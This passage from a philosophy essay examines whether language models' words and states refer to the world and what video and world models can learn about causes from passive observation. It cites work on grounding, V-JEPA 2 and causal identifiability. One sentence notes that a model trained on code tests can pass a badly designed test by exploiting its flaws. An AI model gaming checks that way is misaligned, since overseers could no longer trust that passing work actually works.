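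Putnam might have been expected to sympathise, because he held that his word "elm" referred to elms even though he couldn't tell an elm from a beech. He thought it referred because he belonged to a community in which other people could tell them apart. But he could reply that he had entry and exit rules for plenty of other words. Green (2025), in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, calls Koch's strategy needlessly controversial and proposes an alternative based on the philosopher J. L. Austin, to which Koch has objected. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names* denies that the model joins the human chain, but allows that its output can have meaning and be true or false.

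Koch's argument is good within its scope, but it doesn't show that language models have original intentionality. He says explicitly that he is concerned with what the words refer to, not with what the model refers to by them. Searle could accept the whole argument and add that the names in an encyclopedia refer in much the same way.

### Meaning from relations between words

Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill proposed a second route in *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022). They hold that much of a concept's meaning is its conceptual role, or how it relates to other concepts. Someone understands "bachelor" partly by knowing how it relates to "unmarried" and "man". The distances between a model's vectors may capture many such relations, because they reflect how people use the words.

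As its title suggests, the paper replies to the claim that models' words are meaningless more than it explains how they refer. Its argument works best for a word such as "and", whose meaning may consist entirely in the inferences people make with it. It works less well for "apple" because, by Newman's objection to Russell, a pattern of relations among words can't pick out apples by itself.

It would help a great deal, though, if a few words were already connected to things. Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick gave language models some examples that paired colour words with amounts of red, green and blue light. The largest model could then match other colour words to amounts of light fairly well. It had apparently learned from text how colours relate to each other, and needed only a few examples to map those relations onto the amounts. The model received the amounts as numbers in text, so it didn't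 see any colours. But the result suggests how conceptual role and inherited reference could work together. The text's history could connect some words with things, and the relations between words could then narrow down what the other words refer to.

### Training that selects for the truth

Coelho Mollo and Millière propose a third route, which concerns a model's internal states as well as its words. They first distinguish five things that people have meant by "grounding", which we can illustrate with the word "dog":

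| Kind of grounding | What it connects "dog" with |
|---|---|
| Referential | Dogs |
| Sensorimotor | Images, sounds or movements in the same system |
| Relational | Other words, such as "pet" and "furry" |
| Communicative | What the other person in a conversation takes "dog" to mean |
| Epistemic | A store of information about dogs |

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that only referential grounding solves Harnad's problem. The other kinds of grounding connect one representation with another, and we would still need to know what makes the second one about dogs. This argument seems slightly hasty in the case of the senses. Harnad could say that an eye is a part of the system that dogs affect, not another representation. Coelho Mollo and Millière would answer that being affected by dogs isn't enough, for the reasons that troubled Dretske, and that an indirect connection would work just as well.

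The published version of *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026) gives two conditions for referential grounding. A state must carry information about something in the world, and a history of selection must have given the state the function of carrying that information. Both conditions come from theories such as Millikan's and Neander's.

Text meets the first condition, they say, because the world affects how people write. Word order, for example, often follows the order of events, as in "I came, I saw, I conquered". This information reaches a model only through people, but most of us have also learned about enriched uranium only through other people, and our thoughts are still about uranium. Depending on others to acquire a representation is different from depending on them to interpret it. A child who learns the word "uranium" from her teacher can still refer to uranium when the teacher is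 gone. This distinction answers a common complaint about language models.

The second condition is harder to meet. A model's immediate task in its first stage of training is to predict the next word, and its success depends on what somebody wrote. Developers then train it further on people's preferences. Suppose judges see two answers about when the Golden Gate Bridge opened and prefer the accurate one. One common method adjusts the model directly to make the preferred answer more probable. Another, reinforcement learning from human feedback, uses the judges' choices to train a second model to score answers, then trains the first to get high scores. Either way, if the judges go by accuracy, success depends on when the bridge actually opened. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that internal states which help to produce accurate answers persist because they carry information about the world, and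 so acquire the function of carrying it. The model can still get the date wrong, in which case the state has failed to perform that function.

Critics have replied that this further training is a relatively small part of what makes a model impressive, so it would be odd if it determined whether the model's states are about anything. Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that being impressive is separate from having states about the world, since quite simple animals have such states. I think they are right, but two other difficulties are more serious.

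One objection is that training rewards the judges' approval rather than the truth. When most judges share a mistake, the model gets the same reward for repeating it as for a correct answer. The state might therefore have the function of tracking what judges will accept. A follower of Millikan could reply that judges usually approve of answers because they have checked them, so the truth still explains most of the rewards. That reply works better for the date of a bridge than for subjects in which judges mostly go by how convincing an answer sounds. Coelho Mollo and Millière allow that a model's states may have contents that don't match human concepts, and "what a judge would accept about bridges" might be one of them.

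The other difficulty is that this training may not select the states at all. A model probably has whatever states it uses for the bridge before any judge sees its answers, and the method in their example also limits how far the model can move from its original behaviour. If a state would have survived anyway, it didn't survive because it helped with accuracy. To show that helping with accuracy made the difference, researchers would have to compare training that rewards accuracy with similar training that doesn't, and see which states persist.

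This is one reason their second, more tentative argument matters. They suggest that predicting text can sometimes give a model's internal states a function involving the world, even without any judges. There are far more descriptions than situations, so a model may predict text more efficiently by tracking the situation than by memorising sentences. Their main example is the board state encoded inside Othello-GPT. They think this probably happens only in limited domains, because most writing has nothing like the strict rules of a board game.

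Their view also has a consequence much like the one in Dennett's story of the coin detector. Suppose one model goes through both stages of training, and another goes through only the first but by coincidence ends up with exactly the same numbers. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that some states in the first model are about the world while the identical states in the second are not. Anyone who agrees with Millikan about Swampman should be able to accept this. But it means that examining a model's internal states, however thoroughly, could not by itself show that they have this kind of content.

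### Adding images or a body

In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière also claim that neither images nor a body is necessary or sufficient for a model's referential grounding. A robot called SayCan used a language model to break spoken instructions into steps, and a separate system carried them out. Nobody trained the language model further on whether the robot succeeded, so the robot's movements had no effect on what the model's states were for. But Coelho Mollo and Millière note that developers now train some robot models on images, language and actions together, which favours internal states that help the robot act successfully. They think a body can contribute to grounding in those cases.

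They are more sceptical about CLIP, a model trained to match photographs with captions. They see no clear reason why rewarding correct matches should select for states that track anything in the world beyond the matching task. But tracking dogs seems an excellent way to match pictures of dogs with their captions. If training a model to predict moves can select for states that track a board, it is hard to see why training one to match pictures couldn't select for states that track dogs. CLIP might do well enough with patterns of colour and texture, but that is a question about what it has learned, which researchers could test with probes and activation edits.

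### Solving the problem or going round it

Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025) argue in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* that language models avoid the symbol grounding problem rather than solve it, by using "pre-grounded human content". The model needn't connect words with the world, because people did so before they wrote the training text and do so again when they read the output.

They make the comparison between people and models mathematical. Let *h* be a person's situation, including what she knows and wants to find out. Let *P*ₕᵤₘₐₙ(*h*) be the set of propositions that an ideally careful person could draw from reliable texts in that situation, and *P*ₐᵢ(*h*) the set that a reader draws from the model's output. The model's answer is sound if

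*P*ₐᵢ(*h*) ⊆ *P*ₕᵤₘₐₙ(*h*)

which means that everything in the answer is something the careful person could also have concluded. Anything else in it counts as a hallucination, even if it happens to be true. If she wants to know when the bridge opened, and reliable texts support only 1937, then "1937" is sound and "1936" is not.

People can also reach the world through experience, without texts. Someone who wonders what colour snow is can go outside and look. In the diagram, the model has no such route, and Floridi and colleagues conclude that whatever competence it seems to have with meaning derives from human experience and practices.

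The diagram is a clear way to explain what a hallucination is, but it does little to support the conclusion about grounding. It treats a model's output as a string of symbols until a user interprets it, and Coelho Mollo and Millière deny that the output has meaning only through a user. They accept that models have no unmediated access to the world, but they reject the further assumption that a representation needs such access, which would exclude most people's thoughts about uranium. Floridi and colleagues could reply that those people have experienced something, if not uranium, whereas everything a text-only model has comes second-hand. This difference is real, and Coelho Mollo and Millière agree that it is substantial. But it isn't obvious why having seen snow should help someone think about uranium.

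Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees with Coelho Mollo and Millière that referential grounding is the only kind that matters here, but thinks the vector grounding problem remains unsolved.

### Grounding by degrees

Some recent writers think it is a mistake to ask for a single verdict. Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, objects to picturing reference as a hook that joins one word to one thing. We can't look inside other people to see whether their words are attached to anything, so we judge that someone is talking about Paris in France and not Paris in Texas by how she answers questions, draws distinctions and accepts corrections. Rhee calls this pattern a referential profile and thinks training can store a version of it in a model's numbers. He allows such a model only a derivative kind of reference that depends on human language.

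This is a convincing account of how we *judge* what people refer to. But Putnam's machine would have an excellent profile, since he stipulated that it converses like a person, and he used it to argue that conversing like a person isn't enough for reference. Rhee also needs the chain of human use, which he does keep.

*A Framework for Auditing Grounding Claims* (Quigley and Maynard, 2025; revised October 2026) suggests reporting several measurements instead of deciding whether a system is grounded. An auditor first declares what each symbol is supposed to mean. She then measures how closely the system's interpretation of each symbol matches the declared meaning, whether it holds up under disturbance, and whether the system can interpret new combinations of familiar symbols. She also records which of the mechanisms belong to the system and where they came from. In the paper's example, an agent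 in a simulated grid interprets individual words accurately but fails on a combination that the researchers had held back. The agent's own interpretations of the separate words would have given the right answer if put together, so the fault lay in how it combined them.

One test in the audit bears directly on Coelho Mollo and Millière's second condition. It checks whether a mechanism contributes to success now, and separately whether training kept it *because* it contributes. Quigley and Maynard found evidence that mechanisms in both the grid and a set of word vectors contribute now, but they could not establish in either case why training had kept them. If the reason is hard to establish for an agent in a toy world, it will be much harder to establish for a chatbot.

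They don't claim that a good profile amounts to original intentionality. The auditor supplies the intended meanings, and it is a further question whether the system's states really represent them. A profile is useful because it makes disagreements more specific. Two people can agree that a model's use of "west" is accurate and robust while disagreeing about whether it refers to west.

### Which model is the passive learner?

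A model that has completed only its first stage of training is a passive learner, but most people don't use such a model. According to Koch, it might respond to a question about the capital of France by asking for the capital of Germany. Developers therefore train it further on examples of instructions and good responses. It is still passive at this stage, because it is imitating answers supplied by others.

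In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers and learns from the scores they receive, so its own output helps determine what it learns from. This brings it a little closer to what Davidson required. A judge who knows about the bridge reacts to what the model outputs about it, and the reaction changes the model. But this isn't much like a parent and a child looking at a table, because the model's only connection with the bridge is through text.

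A passive learner can also have states with a function. Suppose developers train a model on judges' choices between answers that a different model produced. The learner has done nothing to produce its data, but by Coelho Mollo and Millière's account, its states could still acquire the function of tracking the truth. Their argument therefore requires that somebody judged the answers by comparing them with the world, but not that the model acted.

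The marker can also be a computer, which runs software the model has written and rewards the model if the software passes a test. The success may concern only what happens inside a computer, and a model can pass a badly designed test by exploiting its flaws. But the result doesn't depend on whether anybody finds the software convincing, so this method avoids the difficulty about judges' opinions.

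By 2026, models also commonly act as agents. Suppose an agent checks a shop's stock before it orders apples. If the shop has run out, the agent's output changes, and if it hasn't, the order leads to apples being delivered. The agent therefore has something like the two kinds of rules that Putnam's machine lacked. It relies on a stock list and doesn't see the apples, but someone who orders by telephone doesn't see them either, and we still take her to be asking for apples.

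It is less obvious which part of such a system represents the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether it is the original model, its temporary state, a planning component or the whole system over time, and suggest that different parts may acquire content in different ways. Suppose a user mentions that her dog is called Biscuit, and the agent saves this in a file. Nothing in the training text was connected to that dog. If "Biscuit" in a later reply refers to the dog, it does so because of the user's message and the saved file. If someone deleted both, the original model would be unchanged, and nothing in it would be about Biscuit.

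## Video models and the limits of learning by watching

Language models can learn about causes from text, because people write down what makes things happen. Video seldom comes with such explanations, so a network trained only on video has to infer causes from the footage, and sometimes no amount of footage is enough to identify them.

Suppose X and Y are each 1 or 0 with equal probability, and they agree 90% of the time. In one world, X causes Y, and Y copies X with probability 0.9. In another, Y causes X in the same way. In both worlds, an observer sees the two values at the same moment.

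| | X causes Y | Y causes X |
|---|---|---|
| Both are 1 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Both are 0 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| They differ | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Y is 1, when we *see* that X is 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Y is 1, when we *set* X to 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

Any record of results, even one with a billion entries, is equally likely in both worlds. An observer with no other reason to favour either world could only guess that setting X to 1 would make Y equal 1 with probability 0.7, which is wrong in both. Someone who can set X can soon learn which world is more likely. If they set X to 1 five times and Y came up 1 each time, the odds would be about 19 to 1 that X causes Y. If Y came up 0 on the first trial, the odds would be 5 to 1 that Y causes X.

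In general, observations alone don't determine what interventions would do. At best they narrow the possible causal arrangements to a set that would all produce the same correlations. Kori and Russo (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models*, describe this as the usual limit on discovering causes from observation.

Observation alone can sometimes settle the direction of a cause. Suppose rain and a sprinkler on a random timer both wet a lawn. Rain and the sprinkler are uncorrelated overall, but on days when the lawn is wet, the absence of rain makes it more likely that the sprinkler was on. If the wet lawn caused the rain and the sprinkler, they would be correlated overall. So an observer could work out that rain wets lawns without intervening, assuming that no hidden factor affects both and that no correlations happen to cancel out. A film also shows the order of events, which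 rules out some causal explanations. But a barometer falls before a storm without causing it, because falling air pressure causes both.

### What passive pairs can recover

Watching can reveal the state of the world very well. Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026) proved this in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* for LeJEPA, a method that trains a network on pairs of observations, such as two frames from the same film. LeJEPA is one of the joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs), which predict a numerical summary of what the network hasn't seen rather than every pixel.

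Let *z* be the hidden state of the world, such as the angles of a robot arm's joints. A camera turns *z* into a picture in a complicated way, and the network turns the picture into a list of numbers, *h*(*z*). Training makes the numbers for the two frames of a pair more similar. The network could do this by giving every picture the same numbers, so the method also requires the numbers to follow a standard normal distribution (a bell curve) across all the pictures.

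The theorem assumes that the hidden state follows a normal distribution too, and drifts between frames according to

*z*′ = *ρz* + √(1 − *ρ*²) *η*

where *η* is random noise and *ρ*, between 0 and 1, measures how similar the two states are. The network then does as well as possible only if *h*(*z*) = *Qz*, where *Q* is a rotation or reflection. In other words, it has to undo everything the camera did to the joint angles, except that it may measure them along different axes.

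The proof depends on how quickly distortions become unpredictable. Any function of the state splits into linear, quadratic, cubic and higher-order parts. The linear part has a correlation of *ρ* between the two frames, the quadratic part *ρ*² and the cubic part *ρ*³. If *ρ* is 0.9, these are 0.9, 0.81 and about 0.73. A network that distorts the true state therefore makes its outputs harder to match between the two frames.

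A learner that never acts can therefore recover the hidden state, but only under strict conditions. Klindt and colleagues also proved that, within a broad class of worlds, only the normal distribution guarantees this. They tested the theory on a simulated arm with two joints. When the joint angles followed the assumed distribution and changed little between frames, the angles accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's numbers. When the pictures came from an arm that had learned to reach for targets, the figure never rose above 50%. The skilled arm broke several of the theorem's assumptions at once, partly because it kept to a small range of positions. What a passive learner can recover thus depends on how the arm it watches moves, and it may learn more from unskilled wandering than from skilled reaching.

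### Why the effects of actions stay open

Pairs of frames show how the state tends to change, but not which changes an action caused. Klindt and colleagues acknowledge that a model would still have to learn this. In *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) worked out the conditions under which a model can learn it when the recordings include the actions. In their simplified world, the next state is *Az* + *Ba* plus noise, where *z* is the current state, *a* is the action, *A* describes what would happen without the action and *B* describes what the action adds.

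Suppose a car is a distance *z* from the middle of its lane, and its distance one second later is *Az* + *Ba*, where *a* is the steering. The driver always steers back in exact proportion to the distance, so *a* = −*z*, and the recordings show that the distance halves every second. *A* could be 1 and *B* 0.5, in which case only the steering brings the car back. *A* could also be 0.7 and *B* 0.2, if the road slopes and would bring the car part of the way back without steering. Both give 0.5*z*, so nobody could learn from these recordings what would happen if the driver let go of the wheel.

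The problem disappears if the driver's steering varies a little when the car is in the same position. Zhang and colleagues proved that the best possible network recovers both the state and the effects of actions if every action varies enough in this way and the state meets a further condition on how predictable it is. But a little variation may not help much in practice. If its standard deviation is *σ*, a network's error about unusual actions can be 1/*σ*² times its error on the recorded ones, which is a hundred times as large when *σ* is 0.1. In their experiments, networks trained without this variation predicted the recorded behaviour accurately but were badly wrong about alternatives.

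Yu (2026), in *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models*, identifies two reasons why recordings may not determine the effects of actions. One is that nobody tried the action. For example, a machine might have a blue button that always pays 50p and a red button that pays either £1 every time or nothing every time. If people press blue in every recording, a learner that copies them will lose 50p a turn if red pays £1. The safest policy without further information is to press each button half the time, which costs 25p a turn on average whichever amount red pays. Pressing red once would show which button pays more, and the learner could then avoid the loss by always pressing that one.

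The other reason is that whoever acted knew something the recording leaves out. Suppose a silent film shows a man who carries an umbrella on half of all days, and it rains on exactly those days. He carries it because he has heard a perfect forecast, but the viewer doesn't know this. The film is equally consistent with our world and with one in which umbrellas cause rain. If we made him carry the umbrella on a day chosen at random, rain would be certain in the world where umbrellas cause it, but would have a probability of 0.5 in ours. These probabilities are like those in the case of the two coins, even though the film includes many days with and without the umbrella.

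Both obstacles concern the data, so a larger network doesn't overcome them. According to Kori and Russo, a prediction of what follows an action counts as a prediction of the action's effect if every relevant action sometimes occurs and nothing unrecorded influences both the action and the outcome. Choosing actions at random satisfies the second condition.

### Two rules that never came to light

Random actions can still be uninformative, as Schwoebel, Semenec and colleagues (2026) found in a small experiment in *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models*. They simulated a software project in which shipping new features adds "debt", or work put off until later, and debt causes bugs. The number of new bugs at each step was the debt divided by an unknown number *k*, rounded down. This and the other unknowns allowed 108 possible sets of rules, and a learner had to find the true one by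 discarding any that disagreed with what happened.

One learner took random actions, while another chose whichever action would best divide the remaining possibilities. Across five hidden sets of rules, the random learner averaged 14.7 steps and the other averaged 11.2. The random learner never identified two of the sets within the limit, both of which had a high *k*. If the debt is only 5, for example, a *k* of 8 and a *k* of 9 both produce no bugs. The difference appears only when debt has built up, which seldom happened with random actions, but the learner that chose its actions built up debt on purpose.

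The first learner, which Schwoebel and colleagues call passive, did act, but it didn't choose its actions for what they would reveal. The experiment therefore shows the value of choosing experiments well, but not of performing them oneself, since anyone who read the second learner's records could have eliminated the same rules. A related test also suggests that the problem was the data. Three language models had to use records of random actions to write a program that reproduced the simulation. The largest, with 30 billion parameters, correctly predicted 33% of the test cases, while two smaller ones managed 43%. When a model received the rules in words, its program got every case right. *ALDER* (2026) applies the same lesson to physical systems. It keeps several sets of equations that fit the existing data and chooses experiments for which they predict different results.

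### A million hours of video and 62 hours of robots

These theorems and toy worlds don't show how much a large network can learn from real video. In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) trained one in two stages, separating watching from learning about actions. In the first stage, a network with up to a billion parameters learned from more than a million hours of internet video and a million still images. The researchers hid patches of each clip and trained the network to predict a summary of the missing parts from the rest. They gave it no descriptions of what the clips showed or what anyone in them was trying to do.

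The researchers froze this network and trained small probes on its output to find out what it had learned. With a probe, the network correctly classified 77.3% of clips in a test that depends on recognising movements, such as pushing something from left to right. In a test of predicting a person's next action in a kitchen, it scored 39.7% with five guesses allowed, a relative improvement of 44% over the best earlier system. When the researchers connected it to a language model, the combined system correctly answered 84% of the questions in one benchmark about the content of videos.

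At this stage the system could not take an action as input. It could anticipate that a cook holding a knife over a tomato was about to slice it, but that is a prediction about what cooks do. Yu proved that such a predictor can't give the right answer for each possible action when the actions have different results, because it has to average over them. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) likewise states that passive video is enough to train a model to predict what happens next, but that predicting what would happen if a particular action were taken requires actions in the data or some way of inferring them.

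In the second stage, Assran and colleagues added a predictor with 300 million parameters and trained it on less than 62 hours of recordings of a robot arm. The predictor learned to predict the summary of the next video frame from the summary of the current frame, the position of the arm and the action. To plan, the full system took a picture of the goal, predicted the results of many possible actions, chose those whose predicted result looked most like the goal, carried out the first step and repeated the process. It picked up and moved objects with arms in two laboratories from which it had no training data, without having been rewarded for the task. Meta reported success rates of 65% to 80% at picking up unfamiliar objects and putting them elsewhere. According to *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), planning took about 16 seconds per action, compared with about 4 minutes for a system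 that had to generate every pixel of the predicted future.

The first network stayed frozen during the second stage. The predictor could get information about where the cup was, or whether the gripper was touching it, only through features that network had learned from watching. So those features were already accurate enough to guide an arm. The predictor still had to learn how the arm's commands change the scene, which took a tiny fraction as much data.

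More surprisingly, the second stage was passive too. People had operated the robots in those recordings by remote control, and the network chose no actions until its training was over. This makes it hard to argue that a system must act to *learn* what actions do, though the network did need records of actions and their results.

In *RoboJEPA*, the newest extension of this approach, Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) kept an updated version of the video network frozen and trained predictors with up to 8 billion parameters. They used 6,692 hours of recorded actions from 12 kinds of robot, more than a hundred times as much data as before. As they used more computing power, the predictors' errors fell steadily and success at planning rose. Only predictors with at least 2 billion parameters kept the gripper closed after grasping an object, while smaller ones often opened it by accident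 and dropped the object. The improvement also depended on the video network, since the original V-JEPA 2 network hadn't produced such steady gains.

### Orbits without gravity

A system can also predict well without having found the underlying rule. Keyon Vafa and colleagues showed this in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025). They trained a transformer on the positions of planets in millions of simulated solar systems, and it learned to predict where the planets would go next with almost perfect accuracy. They wanted to know whether it had discovered anything like Newton's law of gravitation, which gives the same orbits from a force proportional to the product of the two masses and inversely proportional to the square of the distance between them.

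The researchers trained the network further on a few examples of the force acting on a planet to see how it generalised. If it had been using the force all along, those examples should have been enough, but it predicted the force poorly. The researchers then searched for a formula that fit its predictions and got a complicated expression that made no physical sense, and a different one for each sample of solar systems. Similarly, when networks trained on Othello were trained further to predict boards, they often predicted a wrong board that allowed the same legal moves as the correct one.

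One reply is that predicting positions doesn't require knowing the force. Kepler described the planets' paths as ellipses decades before Newton explained them, and anyone who has watched enough of an orbit can extend the curve. In *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), Ziming Liu and colleagues followed this up by having the network treat positions as continuous quantities and making it more robust to small errors. It then learned to fit ellipses. When they also gave it only the most recent positions, it could no longer fit a long curve, and its internal states came to encode the force. That makes sense, because a planet's acceleration depends on where everything is now.

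Another possible reply is that a network might encode the force in its activations but fail to use it during a short period of further training, so poor generalisation doesn't prove that the information is missing. Vafa and colleagues could fairly answer that knowledge a system can't apply to a closely related task is not much of a world model. The two sides are partly measuring different things, since probes and activation edits show what a network encodes and uses for its original task, while further training shows how it handles a new one.

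Neither result has much to do with passivity. Liu and colleagues' network was as passive as the original and received the same kind of data. The results differed because of how the networks could use that data. Newton couldn't experiment on the planets either, although he could experiment with pendulums.

Video models may also keep applying a rule they have learned when the evidence is against it. *World Models Favor Learned Priors over Visual Evidence* (2026) describes a test in which a model first watches a video of objects colliding according to an unusual rule. It then sees half a second of two objects moving before any collision and has to predict the next five seconds. The half-second is the same under the unusual rule and the common one, so only the first video can show which applies. The models' predictions tended to follow the rule that was common in training. They had the evidence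 but made too little use of it, which is a different failure from having no evidence.

### Other people's experiments

In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023), Andrew Lampinen and colleagues pointed out that passive data can be full of other people's interventions, as the Othello transcripts were. A student who reads a laboratory notebook learns from such data, and so did V-JEPA 2 in its second stage.

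Lampinen and colleagues also asked whether a learner could pick up the method of experimenting from records of experiments. Their agents learned only by imitating an expert. Faced with a new system of variables, the expert first changed them to see what happened, then used what it had found to pursue a goal. The agents later did the same with unfamiliar systems, where they discovered and used causal links that had never appeared in the recordings. Language models could also do this after a few written examples of experiments with explanations. A learner like this couldn't tell from coin results alone whether X causes Y, but it could learn from others to find out by setting X, provided it was able to act.

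Records of skilled behaviour are less useful if the experts never do anything unexpected. *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (Ghosh, Paleja and Campbell, 2026) studied simulated agents that have to coordinate, for example to get past each other. The agents' intentions affect what they do but don't appear in the data, so they can mislead a learner about what causes what. When the agents took random actions more often, the learned models became more accurate, and in tests with hostile agents the errors fell by up to two orders of magnitude. Across 1,240 trained models, a more accurate causal diagram no longer went with better performance once the amount of randomness was held constant, so the improvement came from the random actions, which served as interventions in the data.

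Ordinary video probably contains some of this useful randomness. Toddlers drop spoons for no good reason, and adults fumble keys and press the wrong button. But people often act for reasons that the video doesn't show, and most of the things people never try don't appear on video. Whether a million hours of video cont、ains enough accidental experiments is an empirical question, and the answer is likely to differ between learning how spoons fall and learning what medicines do.

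People seem to learn less from others' experiments than from their own. In *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (2026), participants had to identify which objects produced an effect. When the effect required a combination of objects, those who ran their own experiments scored 0.69 and those who only watched scored 0.45. A third group, who planned their own experiments but saw the results of somebody else's, scored 0.12. Their position was a little like that of the kitten in the basket, which could move its legs but not control where it went. They did much worse than the people who only watched, so lack of control can't fully explain their difficulty. Seeing results that don't match the experiments you planned may well be confusing. That confusion would reflect the limits of human attention and memory, and a network that can go over the same recordings many times wouldn't necessarily have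 the same problem.

### What a capable agent has to know

The results so far concern what a learner can get from its data, while *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) concerns what a successful agent must have learned. Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt considered an agent that knows what intervention has been made in its environment and must then make good decisions. They proved that if the agent does well under a wide enough range of interventions, it must have learned an approximately correct causal model, and that better decisions require a more accurate model.

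The two coins show why. Suppose someone sets X to 1 and offers the agent a 70p ticket that pays £1 if Y is 1. The ticket is worth 90p if X causes Y and 50p if Y causes X, so the agent should buy it in the first case and refuse it in the second. An agent that reliably makes the right choice must differ in some way between the two worlds. An outsider could vary the price and the intervention and work out the agent's whole causal model from its choices. So an agent whose evidence was the same in both worlds can meet the standard only by luck or because its makers built in the right assumption.

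In this example, the agent's bets don't affect the coins. The 2024 theorem concerns decisions of this kind, which affect what the agent gains but not the environment it is betting on. A forecaster could therefore satisfy it. The agent must have learned what interventions do, but it doesn't have to intervene itself.

*General agents contain world models* (Richens and colleagues, 2025) studies agents whose actions do change their surroundings. It assumes an agent that can pursue many goals, including ones that take many steps, and that seldom fails when success is possible. Suppose a robot's push sometimes knocks a block off a table. We let the robot choose between knocking the block off at most 30 times in 100 pushes and knocking it off more than 30 times, and its first move shows which goal it has chosen. We then repeat this with other numbers in place of 30. If the robot's choice changes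 at around 30, it is acting as though each push has a probability of about 0.3 of knocking the block off. The researchers proved that an outsider can estimate all the environment's probabilities this way, with an error that shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√*n* for goals of *n* steps. The result doesn't hold for agents that look only one step ahead, because they can do well without knowing these probabilities.

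This is a much stronger conclusion than the good regulator theorem, because the recovered model predicts what each action would lead to. But the word "contain" in the title slightly overstates the result. The proof shows that an agent's choices *determine* a model, which an outsider has to extract. Here too, an enormous table of the right moves would pass without predicting anything. A real network with limited memory couldn't store a table that large, so it is reasonable to expect some internal state that does the predicting. Researchers would still have to look for it, as they did in Othello-GPT.

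The theorems also don't show whether a machine with no outputs has a model of the world. It makes no choices from which anyone could extract a model, but it could still have one.

### Wrong about causes, or about nothing

An observer of the two coins may conclude that X causes Y when Y causes X. That conclusion is wrong, but it is still about X and Y, just as a bad map of Paris is still about Paris. The limits on learning from observation restrict what a system can know, but they don't show that its states are about nothing.

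Causes matter to the debate in two unrelated ways, which are easy to confuse. Fodor and Strawson, among others, asked which of a state's causes the state is about. For a state to be about a purple pyramid in this sense, the pyramid has to affect it, but the state needn't represent the pyramid as causing anything. For example, a baby can see that a lamp is on long before she understands what the switch does.

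Someone could object that many ordinary concepts are essentially causal. Thinking of something as fragile or poisonous involves thinking about what would happen if somebody dropped or swallowed it. Even the idea of a solid object includes the idea that it would stop your hand. A system that knew nothing about interventions might therefore represent only coloured shapes that move in regular ways, and not cups or tables. This is the best argument for connecting the two failures, and it probably shows that a learner with no causal knowledge would have a very limited range of contents, though it would still have some. But a video model usually has some causal knowledge, because it has seen many hands stopped by tables. The observer of the coins lacks one particular fact about causes, which is no reason to think it lacks all of them.

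Causal knowledge also doesn't guarantee that a system's states are about particular things. Even if the observer had established by its own experiments that X causes Y, its predictions would fit any other pair of coins that behaved the same way, much as the coin counter's states fitted the traffic at a road junction.
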